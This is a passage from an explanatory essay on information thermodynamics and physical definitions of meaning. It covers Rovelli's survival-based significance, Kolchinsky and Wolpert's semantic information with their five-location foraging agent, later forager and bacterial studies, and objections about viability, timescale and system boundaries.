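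The system can waste more energy while it adjusts, so nostalgia sets only a minimum for the total waste. Quenneville and Sivak (2018), in *Energy Dissipation and Information Flow in Coupled Markovian Systems*, calculated how close the total comes to this minimum in simple models. If the system adjusts much faster than the signal changes, nostalgia accounts for nearly all the waste. If the two rates are equal, nostalgia accounts for at least half, and if the system is slow, nostalgia can account for very little.

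They also note that, once a system has settled into a steady pattern, its nostalgia equals what other physicists call its learning rate. The amount of information that goes out of date when the signal changes then equals the amount the system regains when it adjusts, so the same number can describe waste or learning. A high learning rate does not guarantee a good sensor. *What we learn from the learning rate* (2017) describes a case in which the sensor with the highest learning rate has a very different design from the one best correlated with its signal, and the second design is more sensible.

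### Efficiency is not a reason to predict

Still and colleagues conclude that any system that keeps a memory must be predictive to reach the greatest possible energy efficiency. But a system can also avoid waste by remembering nothing, so an efficient system need not predict well. In 2017, Still noted that for Szilard's engine at a fixed temperature, one optimal strategy is to store no information and do no work. *Prediction and Dissipation in Biochemical Sensing* (2013) found that model receptors predict a varying chemical signal best when they respond at about the rate at which it varies. For weak signals, the paper's formula for heat also peaks at that rate. Predicting well may therefore take a lot of energy, so a cell needs some reason other than efficiency to do it.

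The theorem also assumes that the system does not affect the signal. Fiderer, Barth and colleagues (2025), in *Information Thermodynamics of Agents*, drop this assumption and study agents whose actions can change what they observe next. In their framework, the most work that an agent can extract per round is, in units of $kT \ln 2$, the long-run average of

$$H(A_t|M_t) - H(S_t|M_t),$$

where $A_t$ is its action, $S_t$ the observation that follows and $M_t$ its memory. An agent gains by predicting its observations, which reduces the second term, but it loses by remembering its own actions, which reduces the first. If it only watches, it can do both jobs well. But suppose that its surroundings simply return each action as the next observation. Remembering the action then makes the prediction perfect and gains nothing, because the two terms always cancel. Fiderer and colleagues conclude that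 efficient agents must balance prediction against forgetting, and that the most predictive agents are generally inefficient. This matters for animals, since a frog that snaps at a fly changes what it sees next.

Even for passive systems, the theorem doesn't identify anything to which a prediction could matter. The warmth of a stone that has lain in the sun all morning is correlated with the air temperature a few minutes from now. The stone therefore has predictive power as Still and colleagues define it, but it does nothing with the prediction and is no worse off if the afternoon turns cold.

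Still and colleagues suggest that waste does matter to organisms, because efficiency brings a competitive advantage. For example, a more efficient molecular motor can carry a larger cargo through a cell. Waste would then matter because it affects the organism's survival and reproduction, not because of the heat itself. Bartlett, Eckford and colleagues (2025), in *The Physics of Life*, make a similar distinction between living things, which use information to keep themselves alive, and systems such as hurricanes, which may persist without any information that matters to them.

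## Meaning defined by survival in a food-seeking agent

Unlike a stone warmed by the sun, an organism falls apart unless it keeps finding food and avoiding danger. Whether it has fallen apart is a physical fact, and two closely related proposals use this fact to define meaning. They treat a correlation as meaningful if it affects whether a system goes on existing.

Rovelli (2016) gave a short version of the idea in *Meaning = Information + Evolution*, inspired by an earlier model by Kolchinsky and Wolpert. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018) then turned the idea into a mathematical theory in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*. According to Herrmann-Pillath (2021), in *The Natural Philosophy of Economic Information*, the physicist Robert Ayres had already identified "survival relevant information" as a distinct kind in a 1994 book. In a DNA molecule,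 for instance, only the parts with a biological function would carry it. But Ayres did not make the concept precise.

### Correlation as a count of impossible combinations

Rovelli starts with a definition of correlation that mentions neither observers nor probabilities. Suppose that system A can be in $N_A$ states and system B in $N_B$ states. If the two had nothing to do with each other, the pair could be in $N_A \times N_B$ states. If something in the physical situation rules out some of these combinations and leaves only $N_{AB}$, the number of bits that A and B have about each other is

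$$\log_2 (N_A \times N_B) - \log_2 N_{AB}.$$

Each end of a compass needle can be a north or a south magnetic pole, which would allow four combinations if the ends were independent. One of Maxwell's equations forbids a needle with two north poles or two south poles, so only two combinations are possible. Each end therefore has $\log_2 4 - \log_2 2 = 1$ bit of information about the other. Rovelli (2024), in *Princeton seminars on physics and philosophy*, gives a more everyday example in which two balls, each in one of two boxes, are joined by a chain too short to stretch from one box to the other.

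The count gives a nonzero result only when some combinations are impossible. A fire alarm that is right nine times in ten has zero information by this count, because all four combinations of fire and ringing sometimes happen. For such cases Rovelli compares the actual probabilities $p(x,y)$ with the probabilities $\tilde p(x,y) = p(x)\,p(y)$ that would hold if the two variables were independent. The difference between the entropies of these two distributions is Shannon's mutual information, which is 0.53 bits for the alarm.

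Even this crude notion depends on what could happen as well as on what does. Two red things are correlated only if each could have been another colour but the two always match. Rovelli does not think this makes the definition less physical, because physics itself describes the states a system can be in. But he does raise "a small red flag", which is that these possibilities may be something that creatures that live by using information have imposed on nature, rather than part of its basic structure.

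Correlations are also too common for correlation alone to count as meaning. The colour of glowing metal is correlated with its temperature, and the direction of light with the position of its source. Rovelli therefore needed a way to pick out the few correlations that are meaningful.

### A bacterium that swims towards food

Living things use energy to stay away from thermal equilibrium, the state of high entropy into which a dead organism soon decays. Rovelli uses this as his criterion for life, though he admits the choice is rather arbitrary. By this criterion, an organism is alive as long as its entropy stays below some threshold.

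Let $x$ be something about the inside of the organism and $y$ something about its surroundings. $P$ is the probability that the organism will have crossed the threshold, and so died, by a certain time. $\tilde P$ is the same probability after we erase the correlation between $x$ and $y$, by replacing $p(x,y)$ with $\tilde p(x,y)$. Each value of $x$ and each value of $y$ then occurs as often as before, but they go together at random. The significance of the correlation is

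$$M = \tilde P - P,$$

and Rovelli calls the correlation directly meaningful if $M$ is not zero.

His example is a bacterium whose internal state makes it swim left or right when food is scarce. Suppose food is equally likely to be on either side, and the bacterium starves 20% of the time if it swims towards the food and 80% if it swims away. If its internal state always matches the food's position, $P$ is 0.2. If we erase the correlation, the bacterium swims the right way only half the time, so $\tilde P$ is 0.5 and $M$ is 0.3. The internal state of a mutant that always swims away from food also has 1 bit of mutual information with the food's position, but its $M$ is −0.3. The sign of $M$ therefore distinguishes cases like the original and rewired alarms, which mutual information does not.

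When food is plentiful, the bacterium survives whichever way it swims, and $M$ is zero. Rovelli still counts the correlation as indirectly meaningful, because it could affect the bacterium's survival when food is scarce. His wider definition also covers any correlation whose loss would make an organism less likely to acquire meaningful information later. It therefore allows reading a newspaper to provide meaningful information, even though doing so is unlikely to prolong the reader's life. One correlation can be meaningful because it leads to a second, which leads to a third that does affect survival. This wider definition is less precise than $M$, which we can calculate for a given time and place, because a great many correlations might lead to something useful in some other situation.

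Rovelli also derives a modest notion of truth. The state that makes the bacterium swim right means "food is on the right", and if the food is on the left, the information in that state is not true. Truth in this sense depends on whether acting on the state works, which Rovelli compares to judging a scientific theory by the success of its predictions. A state can therefore be false on a single occasion, but $M$ alone cannot show this because it is an average over many occasions. The state's content comes from what it makes the bacterium do and from the conditions that would make that action useful, much as the content of the frog's signal in Millikan's theory comes from the mechanism that snaps.

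Rovelli uses the same definition to distinguish a signal from an ordinary link in a chain of causes. The ring of his phone is a signal because a beep or a vibration could easily replace it and because it is correlated with a call. In biological signalling, losing such a correlation could harm the organism. Rovelli offers this account only as "the crucial first link of the chain" from physics to the mind. He does not claim that human thought and language are nothing more than this, and he attributes the rest of the chain to brains, languages and societies.

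The formula for $M$ has no term for evolution, despite the title of Rovelli's paper. Evolution explains why the world contains so many meaningful correlations, since bacteria that swim towards food have outlived those that swim at random. His later definitions include evolution directly. In the 2024 seminars, information is meaningful if erasing the correlation reduces the organism's Darwinian advantage, and Covoni and Rovelli (2025), in *Tractatus Quanticus*, define meaning as "evolutionarily or biologically relevant information". These tests can give a different result from $M$. Pacific salmon follow the smell of their home stream to the place where they breed and die. A salmon that lost the scent might live longer, which would make $M$ negative, but it would leave no offspring.

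### Scrambling a correlation piece by piece

$M$ measures how much a correlation affects a system's survival, but not how many bits of the correlation have that effect. Kolchinsky and Wolpert imagine a system with 1,001 bits of information about its surroundings. One bit concerns which of two places contains food, and the other 1,000 have no effect on whether the system survives. Erasing all 1,001 bits would harm the system exactly as much as erasing the one about food.

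Their definition is meant to find that one bit. A system may have a lot of Shannon information about its surroundings, but Kolchinsky and Wolpert count as semantic only the part that is "causally necessary for the system to maintain its own existence". Before applying the definition, a researcher has to choose the boundary between the system and its environment, how long to follow them, and how probable each combination of their states is at the start. For humans, they suggest a timescale between a tenth of a second, about the fastest anyone can react, and a century.

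The researcher also needs a measure of viability, which is how well the system keeps itself in existence. Kolchinsky and Wolpert use negative entropy:

$$V = -H(X_\tau) = \sum_{x} p(x_\tau)\log_2 p(x_\tau),$$

where $X_\tau$ is the system's state at the final time $\tau$. The more uncertain that state is, the lower the viability. This makes sense because very few arrangements of matter are alive. They cite an estimate that the possible arrangements of the atoms in an *E. coli* bacterium outnumber the living ones by a factor of about $2^{46{,}000{,}000}$. If a system has $N$ possible states, of which only $N_v$ are viable, then approximately

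$$P(\text{viable}) \le \frac{\log_2 N - H}{\log_2 N - \log_2 N_v}.$$

Suppose there are $2^{100}$ states and $2^{10}$ of them are viable. If the entropy is 55 bits, the probability of being viable is at most about 1/2. If the entropy rises to 91 bits, this upper limit falls to about 1/10.

But low entropy does not guarantee survival, since a system could reliably be in a state that is not viable. It also does not guarantee that the system remains the same kind of thing. Kolchinsky and Wolpert point out that a human and a rhinoceros both have low entropy. They considered using the probability of being in a viable state instead, but nobody can list the viable states of even a bacterium. Another candidate was the distance from thermal equilibrium, but a system in contact with both a hot body and a cold one may have no equilibrium to measure from.

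With these choices made, the test compares what happens to the system with what would have happened if it had lacked some of its information. In a full scrambling, the researcher replaces the starting probabilities $p(x_0,y_0)$ with $p(x_0)\,p(y_0)$, as Rovelli does, and lets the system and environment evolve under the same laws. The value of the information is the viability the system actually reaches minus the viability it reaches after the scrambling.

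A partial scrambling destroys only some of the information. The researcher sorts the environment's states into groups, using a function $\phi$ that assigns each state $y_0$ to a group, and then sets

$$\hat p(x_0|y_0) = p(x_0|\phi(y_0)).$$

The system keeps its information about which group the environment's state belongs to, but loses information about which state in that group it is. The scrambling changes nothing if every state has its own group, and is complete if all the states are in one group. Statisticians and physicists call this kind of grouping coarse-graining.

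Some groupings leave the system's viability exactly where it was. Of these, the one that preserves the fewest bits is the optimal intervention. Everything it destroys was meaningless to the system, and destroying any more would change the system's viability. Kolchinsky and Wolpert use it for three further definitions:

- The amount of semantic information is the mutual information that remains after the optimal intervention.
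- Semantic efficiency is this amount divided by the original mutual information. For the system with 1,001 bits, it is about 0.1%.
- The semantic content of a system's state $x_0$ is the probability of each state of the environment, given $x_0$, after the optimal intervention.

### Five places to find food

Kolchinsky and Wolpert demonstrate the theory with a simulated agent in a row of five locations, numbered 1 to 5. Food is equally likely to be at any of them. The agent starts at location 3 with an internal state called its target, which always matches the location of the food. At each step it moves towards its target, and it eats if it comes within one location of the food. If it does not eat, its food reserve falls by one per step, from 5 down to 0. At 0 it is dead, and its chance of coming back to life is about 1 in $10^{34}$. The researchers gave the dead condition an entropy of 100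 bits because there are many more ways of being dead than alive. They followed the agent for five steps.

There are five equally likely locations, so the mutual information between target and food is $\log_2 5 \approx 2.32$ bits. But food at location 2, 3 or 4 is already within the agent's reach, and it will eat whichever of the three its target is. The optimal intervention puts these locations in one group, which has a probability of 3/5, and keeps locations 1 and 5 separate, each with a probability of 1/5. The information that remains is the entropy of the groups:

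$$-\tfrac{1}{5}\log_2\tfrac{1}{5} - \tfrac{3}{5}\log_2\tfrac{3}{5} - \tfrac{1}{5}\log_2\tfrac{1}{5} \approx 0.46 + 0.44 + 0.46 \approx 1.37 \text{ bits}.$$

The agent's semantic efficiency is therefore 1.37/2.32, or about 0.6. The other 0.95 bits are accurate but make no difference to whether it lives.

Working through the rules by hand shows why no coarser grouping is enough. The figures below ignore the model's small chance that the food decays before the agent eats it.

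| Locations the agent can still tell apart | Bits preserved | Chance of starving |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 2.32 | 0 |
| 1, 2–4 and 5 | 1.37 | 0 |
| 1–3 and 4–5 | 0.97 | 1 in 15 |
| 1 and 2–5 | 0.72 | 1 in 10 |
| None | 0 | 6 in 25 |

In the last row, the agent starves only when the food is at one end (probability 2/5) and its random target fails to bring it next to the food (probability 3/5). The agent's information therefore has a significance of about 0.24 by Rovelli's measure. A death adds 100 bits of entropy, so a 24% chance of death adds about 24 bits. Kolchinsky and Wolpert report a slightly lower value, 22.1 bits, which would make sense if food sometimes decays before even a well-informed agent reaches it.

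They then compare this value with the least work needed to acquire the information. By the physics of the one-molecule engine, acquiring 2.32 bits takes at least $2.32 \times kT\ln 2$ of work, which could otherwise have lowered the agent's own entropy by 2.32 bits. The information's value is about 9.5 times this minimum (22.1/2.32). For an agent with only the 1.37 bits that matter, the ratio would be about 16. Kolchinsky and Wolpert do not claim that the agent actually does this minimum work, since acquiring the information could take more, or something in the environment could have done the work.

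The 1.37 bits are a firmer result than the 22.1 because they depend on where food is within reach, whereas the 22.1 depends mainly on the 100 bits the modellers assigned to death. With 200 bits, the value would roughly double, but the amount of semantic information would stay the same. In real life the ratio can be enormous. In another of their examples, a system has 1 bit about which of two places holds a hamburger containing a million joules, and has time to visit only one. Without that bit, it would gain half a million fewer joules on average, which at room temperature is more than $10^{26}$ times the minimum energy the bit requires.

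The optimal intervention also changes what the agent's internal states are about:

| Target | What it indicates before scrambling | Semantic content | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Food at 1 | Food at 1 | 2.32 |
| 2, 3 or 4 | Food at that exact location | Food at 2, 3 or 4, each equally likely | 0.74 |
| 5 | Food at 5 | Food at 5 | 2.32 |

Targets 2, 3 and 4 become synonyms, meaning something like "food within reach". The scores in the last column come from the same formula as Isaac's scores for smoke and fire, applied only to the correlations that remain after the scrambling. Weighted by how often each target occurs, the scores average 1.37 bits.

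The content of an internal state is sometimes ambiguous. A system might have information about two equally good sources of food but time to reach only one. Scrambling the information about just one source would do no harm, but scrambling both would. This case has two optimal interventions, which assign different contents to the same internal state. Kolchinsky and Wolpert interpret this as redundancy, meaning that the system has a spare source of semantic information.

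In a variant of the model, the agent moves away from its target. The mutual information is still 2.32 bits, and the amount of semantic information is still 1.37 bits because it includes every bit that affects viability, whether the effect is good or bad. But the information's value is now −13.7 bits, because this agent always moves away when the food is at the far end, whereas an agent with a random target sometimes moves towards the food.

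Kolchinsky and Wolpert regard a negative value as their version of misrepresentation. This is an odd use of the word, because by their own definition of content, the fleeing agent's target 1 means that there is food at location 1, and there always is. The content is true, but the agent uses it badly. On Rovelli's account, a state that sends the agent right would mean that food is on the right, so the same state would be false.

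### A rock, a hurricane and a bird

Kolchinsky and Wolpert intended the definition to apply to any physical system, whether or not it is alive. They give three informal examples:

| System | Timescale | Scrambling | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rock in a field | One year | Swap rocks between fields | Hardly any change in how many crumble |
| A hurricane over the Caribbean in summer | One hour | Move it to another warm sea with cool air above | It keeps going about as well |
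| A bird that has hidden food in a forest | One year | Put it in a random environment | It cannot find its stores and is more likely to die |

The rock lasts because it changes slowly. The hurricane, like an organism, is far from equilibrium and needs a constant flow of energy from the warm ocean to the cold air, but it does not need a record of where it is. Only the bird relies on a match between its memory and the details of its surroundings. The definition thus distinguishes things that use information to persist from things that persist without it, even if they use energy to do so. A smaller disturbance can destroy part of the match. In an account of later work, the University of Rochester describes moving such a bird 100 feet to a different part of its forest, which cuts some of its correlations with its surroundings.

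The result for the hurricane depends on considering only warm seas. If the starting probabilities also included cool seas, strong storms would tend to be over warm water, and moving a strong storm onto cool water would weaken it. The storm's strength would then carry some information that mattered to its survival.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert accept that the researcher normally chooses the starting probabilities, the timescale and the boundary of the system. They suggest that one could instead search for the choices that give the highest value or amount of semantic information. Such a search might automatically pick out the agents in a physical system, since they propose that something is an autonomous agent to the extent that it has a lot of semantic information. The search remains a proposal, and *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* (2026), a more recent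 paper on agents, still lets the observer draw the boundary and leaves for later whether results hold when the boundary moves.

Under this definition, semantic information also has a direction. The mutual information between a bacterium and the nutrient solution around it is the same both ways, but the bacterium has semantic information about the solution because scrambling the correlation between them affects the bacterium's viability. The solution would have semantic information about the bacterium only if the solution's own persistence depended on that correlation.

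### Information that arrives along the way

The simulated agent had all its information about the food from the start and never updated its target. Kolchinsky and Wolpert call this kind of information, which includes the bird's memory of its food stores, stored semantic information. A bacterium that senses chemicals as it swims keeps acquiring new information, which they call observed semantic information.

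To measure what a system acquires as it goes along, they use transfer entropy. This is the number of bits that the environment's present state reveals about the system's next state, beyond what the system's own present state reveals:

$$T_{Y\to X} = I(X_{t+1};Y_t|X_t) = H(X_{t+1}|X_t) - H(X_{t+1}|X_t,Y_t).$$

Schreiber introduced transfer entropy in *Measuring Information Transfer* because mutual information has no direction. Adding a time delay does not solve the problem, because two systems can share information through a common history or influence without passing any to each other. For example, the current reading on one accurate clock is perfectly correlated with the reading a minute later on another across town. The transfer entropy between them is zero, because each clock's own reading already determines its next one.

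Now suppose that food is at A or B with equal probability. The agent starts with no information about which, so its stored information is zero. During the first step, it senses the food and records the location. The agent's initial state leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about what it will record, and the food's location removes that uncertainty, so the transfer entropy is 1 bit.

To test whether this bit is meaningful, Kolchinsky and Wolpert scramble how the agent responds to the environment at each step, leaving the starting state and the environment's response to the agent unchanged. When the agent's response is fully scrambled, it records A or B at random and finds the food only half the time. As with stored information, they then look for the grouping of the environment's states that preserves the least transfer entropy without changing the agent's viability. The transfer entropy preserved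 by this grouping, added up over all the steps, is the observed semantic information.

They can then define observation physically as acquiring information that helps a system maintain itself. Almost any physical contact creates correlations, so a stone that warms in the morning sun acquires information about the weather, but it does not observe the weather in this sense.

The environment's information about a system can also affect the system's survival. Kolchinsky and Wolpert give the example of an artificial pancreas, which measures a diabetic person's blood glucose and delivers insulin. If the person is the system and the device is part of the environment, scrambling the information flowing from person to device would endanger the person. Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest that similar measures could apply to information passing between parts of the same body, such as the signals that keep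 its internal conditions steady.

### Neither a designer nor a past

Economists and game theorists have long measured the value of information by how much it helps somebody achieve an assumed goal. For example, tomorrow's share prices are valuable to a trader who wants to make money. Kolchinsky and Wolpert object that an outsider chooses the goal, so the information is meaningful to the scientist who describes the system, not to the system itself. The sprinkler and the one-molecule engine had the same weakness, since people decided what they were for. Survival seems different because a system that fails to maintain itself stops existing, regardless of what anybody wanted from it.

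But in the 2018 theory the scientist still chooses the measure of viability, as Kolchinsky and Wolpert admit. They argue in defence that a measure of viability applies to every physical system, unlike a measure of profit, and that continuing to exist is a precondition for achieving almost any other goal over time. They add that it may be possible to derive the measure from how the system and its environment behave, for instance from the conditions they tend to settle into. Bartlett and colleagues, who include Kolchinsky, go further and describe viability as emerging from the system's own dynamics, without anybody imposing it. The simulated agent fits this description only in part, because the modellers wrote the rules that make its death almost irreversible.

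Kolchinsky and Wolpert also decline to base meaning on evolutionary history, as teleosemantics does. A theory based on natural selection applies only to things that natural selection has shaped, so it leaves out non-living systems. It is also unclear how it would apply to protocells, the simple cell-like structures that may have preceded life, or to organisms built in a laboratory. They wanted to define meaning by how a system behaves in its present environment, whatever its origin. Bartlett and colleagues distinguish semantic from genetic information on the same basis. Genetic information arises in populations that reproduce, whereas a single organism can have semantic information even if it belongs to no such population.

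Herrmann-Pillath adopts their measure but gives it an evolutionary interpretation. He argues that the objection about history applies only to some versions of evolutionary theory. Organisms often put an old trait to a new use, so a trait's function can change with its context, and an evolutionary account need not tie function to past selection. This makes the evolutionary view more flexible, but it also means accepting that what a trait does now can matter more than what it was selected for.

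Under teleosemantics, the mental states of Swampman, the chance duplicate of Donald Davidson, have no meaning because he has no evolutionary history. Under a definition that doesn't depend on history, they could have meaning, and for observed information they do. If Swampman sees a car coming, he steps out of its way, and scrambling the connection between the traffic and his brain would make him more likely to die. Researchers could run the same test on a creature that flicks its tongue at dark specks and resembles no known species, by scrambling the connection between specks and flicks and seeing whether the creature starved.

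Whether Swampman has meaningful stored information is harder to settle, because mutual information is defined over a range of possible cases, each with a probability, and someone has to choose which cases to include besides his. If they are people like Davidson, each with a duplicate who appears near home, then Swampman's memory of where Davidson lives is correlated with the location of the house and could help keep him alive. If they are all the creatures that lightning might have assembled in the swamp, their memories match their surroundings only by luck, so there is no correlation to scramble. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's definition permits either choice. The choice is easier for an ordinary bird, because events in its own past produced both its memory and its food stores.

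## Tests on foragers and bacteria, and objections to the survival definition

Kolchinsky and Wolpert's agent lived for five steps in a world of five locations, which is enough to illustrate their definition but not to test it. Researchers have since applied the definition to more lifelike foragers, to bacteria and to synthetic cells. Their results give a better idea of how much information a system needs to stay alive, and of what the definition leaves the researcher to decide.

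### A forager with a faulty sensor

*Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents* (Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues, 2023) simulates a forager that crosses a square field at constant speed, burning fuel as it goes. Items of food appear in random places and later decay. The forager moves in a straight line until an item comes within range of its sensor. It turns towards the item and keeps going until it runs into food, which adds a tenth of a tank of fuel. It dies when the tank is empty, and its viability is its expected lifetime.

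The team scrambled the forager's information by adding a random error to the direction in which it turned. If the error can be anything up to a fraction $\eta$ of a half-turn on either side, the sensor supplies $\log_2(1/\eta)$ bits each time it detects food. An error of up to 180° leaves no information, and an error of up to 90° leaves 1 bit. The team ran the simulation 10,000 times at each of 200 noise levels.

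Noise barely shortened the forager's life until it passed a threshold, beyond which life expectancy fell steeply. The threshold exists because the forager picks up any food within a collection radius $r$, so a slightly wrong heading still takes it close enough. If the sensor has a range of $R$, the information needed to avoid ever missing is

$$\log_2 \pi - \log_2 \sin^{-1}\frac{r}{R}$$

bits per detection. In the main simulations $R$ was four times $r$, so errors of up to 14.5° were almost harmless and the threshold was about 3.6 bits. Foragers with good sensors started with half a tank of fuel and lasted about 750 time steps on average, which would otherwise have taken 15 full tanks. By the team's formula, a forager with a useless sensor lasts for less than one.

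Sowinski and colleagues also introduced viability per bit, which is how much extra life a small increase in the sensor's information brings. It peaks around the threshold. The reason is easiest to see for food that the forager detects at the very edge of its range:

| Bits per detection | Largest error | Chance of reaching the food |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 180° | 8% |
| 1 | 90° | 16% |
| 2 | 45° | 32% |
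| 3 | 22.5° | 64% |
| 3.6 | 14.5° | 100% |
| 5 | 5.6° | 100% |

Below the threshold, each bit doubles the chance of success, so it adds more than the bit before. Above it, the forager never misses, and further bits only straighten its path a little. The threshold stayed the same when the team changed the forager's speed, used the median lifetime instead of the mean, or made the forager wander at random when it had no food in range.

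The threshold only approximates semantic information as Kolchinsky and Wolpert defined it. The team tracked only the forager's heading and the nearest item of food, and tried one kind of scrambling instead of searching for the kind that preserves the fewest bits. The original definition also requires that scrambling leave viability exactly unchanged. Even a tiny error makes the forager's path slightly longer, so on a strict reading every bit matters, and a perfect sensor supplies infinitely many bits. In practice, researchers have to decide how much loss of viability to ignore.

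Brand, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Information in MC*, made this decision explicit by ignoring losses of up to 10%. ("MC" stands for molecular communication, or signalling with chemicals.) They simulated a bacterium on a 10-by-10 grid with a moving source of food. The bacterium goes straight while it senses some food and no less than it did a step earlier. Otherwise it moves at random. It starves after 20 steps without eating. It can normally count up to nine items of food nearby. The team lowered this limit and recorded how many bacteria survived 200 steps.

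A counting limit of four was enough when the source produced two or three items per step, and a limit of three was enough when it produced one. More food required a higher limit because a bacterium with a low limit hits that limit almost everywhere near the source, and then can't tell whether the food is getting denser. This study follows the original definition more closely than the forager study does, since its goal is to find the least transfer entropy that keeps survival nearly as high as before, but it covers only a simulated bacterium and a short list of possible limits.

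### Real bacteria and synthetic cells

Real bacteria need surprisingly little information to find their way. *E. coli* swims in straight runs of about a second, separated by tumbles that turn it in a new direction. It cannot steer, but it tends to run for longer when the concentration of an attractive chemical is rising, so it drifts towards the source. In *E. coli chemotaxis is information-limited*, Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2021) measured how much information about the change in concentration reaches an enzyme early in the cell's signalling pathway. They held hundreds of cells still, changed the concentration around them in small steps, and used fluorescent proteins to record the enzyme's response. They also recorded the enzyme's random fluctuations at a constant concentration and tracked freely swimming cells.

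The information rate was $0.22\,g^2$ bits per second, where $g$ is the steepness of the gradient per millimetre. If the concentration rises by a factor of about 2.7 over 5 millimetres, $g$ is 0.2 and the cell gets about 0.009 bits per second, or roughly one bit every two minutes. The cell would need about 1 bit per second to know for certain before each tumble whether conditions were improving. But a slight bias in each decision adds up over many runs. The team calculated that 0.01 bits per second would allow a cell to climb a gradient at up to 6% of its swimming speed. Real cells climbed at about 66% of the highest speed that their information allowed.

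In a follow-up study, *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules* (2024), Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues calculated how much information the molecules arriving at a cell's surface could supply. In shallow gradients, the cells captured only about a hundredth of this information, mainly because their signalling pathway is noisy.

These are measurements of living cells, but not of semantic information. Mattingly and colleagues measured transfer entropy, and they identified the change in concentration, rather than the concentration itself, as the part of the signal that matters for climbing. But they measured the cells' performance by speed rather than survival. Their 66% is also a ratio of speeds, whereas Kolchinsky and Wolpert's semantic efficiency is a ratio of bits. A direct test would have to scramble the cells' information, for instance by making some cells respond to the concentrations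 that other cells were encountering, and then count the deaths.

Synthetic cells are tiny compartments that researchers fill with selected biological molecules. Ruzzante and colleagues applied the survival definition to them in 2023. In *On Drug Delivery System Parameter Optimisation via Semantic Information Theory* (2025), Lekić, Zoofaghari and colleagues calculate how much information such cells would need to detect signals from cancer cells and respond by making a drug. The study uses the definition itself, but in a model rather than a laboratory, and for a task that engineers gave the cells. *Foundations of Future Communication Systems* (2026), a workshop report, lists the study under "synthetic cell communication models", and Brand and colleagues object that it leaves out the continuing exchange of information between a cell and its surroundings.

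Bartlett and colleagues described some possible experiments in 2025. In one, simple self-copying molecules would sit in a flow reactor under light that switches between weak green and strong orange, each of which favours different molecules. If one period of light helps predict the next, the mixture of molecules left over from the last period acts as a memory. Theory predicts that this memory can increase the output of new molecules in proportion to the mutual information between successive periods. In another, a varying voltage would drive a chemical garden, a mineral structure that grows in solution. Researchers would make the voltage pattern more complex and see whether the garden's internal activity became more complex too.

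The reactor experiment would measure how information affects copying, which Bartlett and colleagues treat as a special kind of semantic information. The garden experiment could show that a chemical system tracks its surroundings, but it would measure semantic information only if researchers also showed that this tracking helped the garden to last. So far, researchers have used the definition to calculate values only for simulations and models, and the measurements on real cells are of a closely related quantity.

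### Who decides what counts as survival?

The studies also differ on whether viability is a fact about the system or a choice by the researcher. Kolchinsky and Wolpert wrote that it is "exogenously determined by the scientist", whereas Sowinski, Kolchinsky and colleagues called it endogenous, meaning that it comes from the system itself.

Each description is partly right, because the scientist chooses the viability function and the system's physics determines its value. No one assigns the forager a reward for finding food. Once an empty tank counts as death, the forager's movements and the food supply determine how long it lives. But the modellers decided that an empty tank counts as death, and that the length of the forager's life was what mattered. Sowinski and colleagues partly concede this when they mention "a subtlety" about what it means for a system to exist.

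Later papers define viability in very different ways. Wolpert and Korbel (2025), in *What does it mean for a system to compute?*, suggest that it could be a system's distance from equilibrium, the work it would need to return to some desired condition, or its gain in a resource such as carbon or phosphorus, depending on the case. Lekić and colleagues go further, modelling a cancer cell whose "viability" measures how well a drug treats it. The information in this model matters to the doctor rather than to the cell, although the measure may be a good way to choose a dose.

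The choice of viability measure may make little difference for an ordinary animal looking for food, because most reasonable measures fall sharply when it dies. The timescale matters more. In Kolchinsky and Wolpert's model, the agent takes five steps to starve and the world contains one meal. If viability is the chance of being alive after four steps, the agent has no semantic information, because it survives that long whatever it knew. After five steps the amount is 1.37 bits. By the tenth step it is zero again, because almost every agent is dead, including those that found the meal. This is a good reason to prefer expected lifetime, the measure used in the forager study, which doesn't require a fixed end point.

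Results also depend on where the researcher draws the system's boundary. If the system is a bird, its memory of where it hid its food is information about its environment. If the system also includes the hidden food, the same correlation between memory and food lies inside the system and is not about the environment, though the bird will still starve without it. Kolchinsky and Wolpert also assume a fixed boundary and leave growing systems for future work, although organisms constantly take in and lose matter.

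Moving the system's boundary can even make useful information harmful. A worker honeybee that stings a bear usually dies, so information about the bear has negative value if the system is the bee. The same information may save the colony, so it can have positive value if the system is the colony. Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest searching for the boundary that gives information the highest value. Here that would be the colony's boundary, but choosing it would not explain what the signals in the bee's brain mean to the bee.

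### Dying for offspring, idle knowledge and lucky mistakes

Pacific salmon might live longer if they lost the scent that leads them to the stream where they breed and die. If so, the information in the scent has negative value, which Kolchinsky and Wolpert treat as misrepresentation. But a salmon that finds its home stream is not mistaken about where it is.

Bartlett and colleagues suggest addressing this problem by counting growth and replication, as well as survival, among an organism's goals. They draw on research into the fitness value of information, or how much a signal can speed up a population's growth. Suppose that wet and dry years are equally likely, and that a plant can produce one kind of seed that survives only in wet years and another that survives only in dry years. Without a forecast, the best long-run strategy is to produce equal numbers of both and lose half of them every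 year. With a forecast that is right nine times in ten, the plant can put 90% of its seeds into the kind that the forecast favours. This raises the population's average growth by 0.53 doublings a year, which equals the mutual information between the forecast and the weather.

Counting offspring gives a better answer for the salmon. But mules are almost always sterile, so on this measure nothing a mule sees would mean anything to it, whereas the survival definition applies easily to mules. A researcher could use survival for mules and reproduction for salmon, but justifying the switch would require a further account of what an animal's signals are for, which the survival definition was supposed to make unnecessary.

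Human knowledge raises a different problem. Most people could forget the date of the Battle of Hastings without shortening their lives, so on the strict definition their knowledge of it is meaningless. Rovelli's looser category of indirectly meaningful information might include the date, but Kolchinsky and Wolpert's definition would still assign it the wrong content. Their definition merges states whose differences don't affect survival, as it merged three of the agent's targets into "food within reach". The thought that the battle took place in 1066 would therefore have the same content as the thought that it took place in 1067. Mathematical knowledge fits even less well. A researcher couldn't scramble the correlation between people's beliefs and whether 17 is prime, because there are no cases in which 17 isn't prime.

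False beliefs can also be useful. Suppose villagers avoid certain marshes because they wrongly believe that spirits live there, and these are mostly the marshes where mosquitoes carry malaria. Scrambling the correlation between the belief and the marshes would cause more deaths, so the information has positive value. By Kolchinsky and Wolpert's method, its content is roughly that the marsh is dangerous, which is usually true, unlike the villagers' belief that it contains spirits. Together with the salmon, whose accurate information shortens its life, this example shows that the value of information is not a test of its truth.

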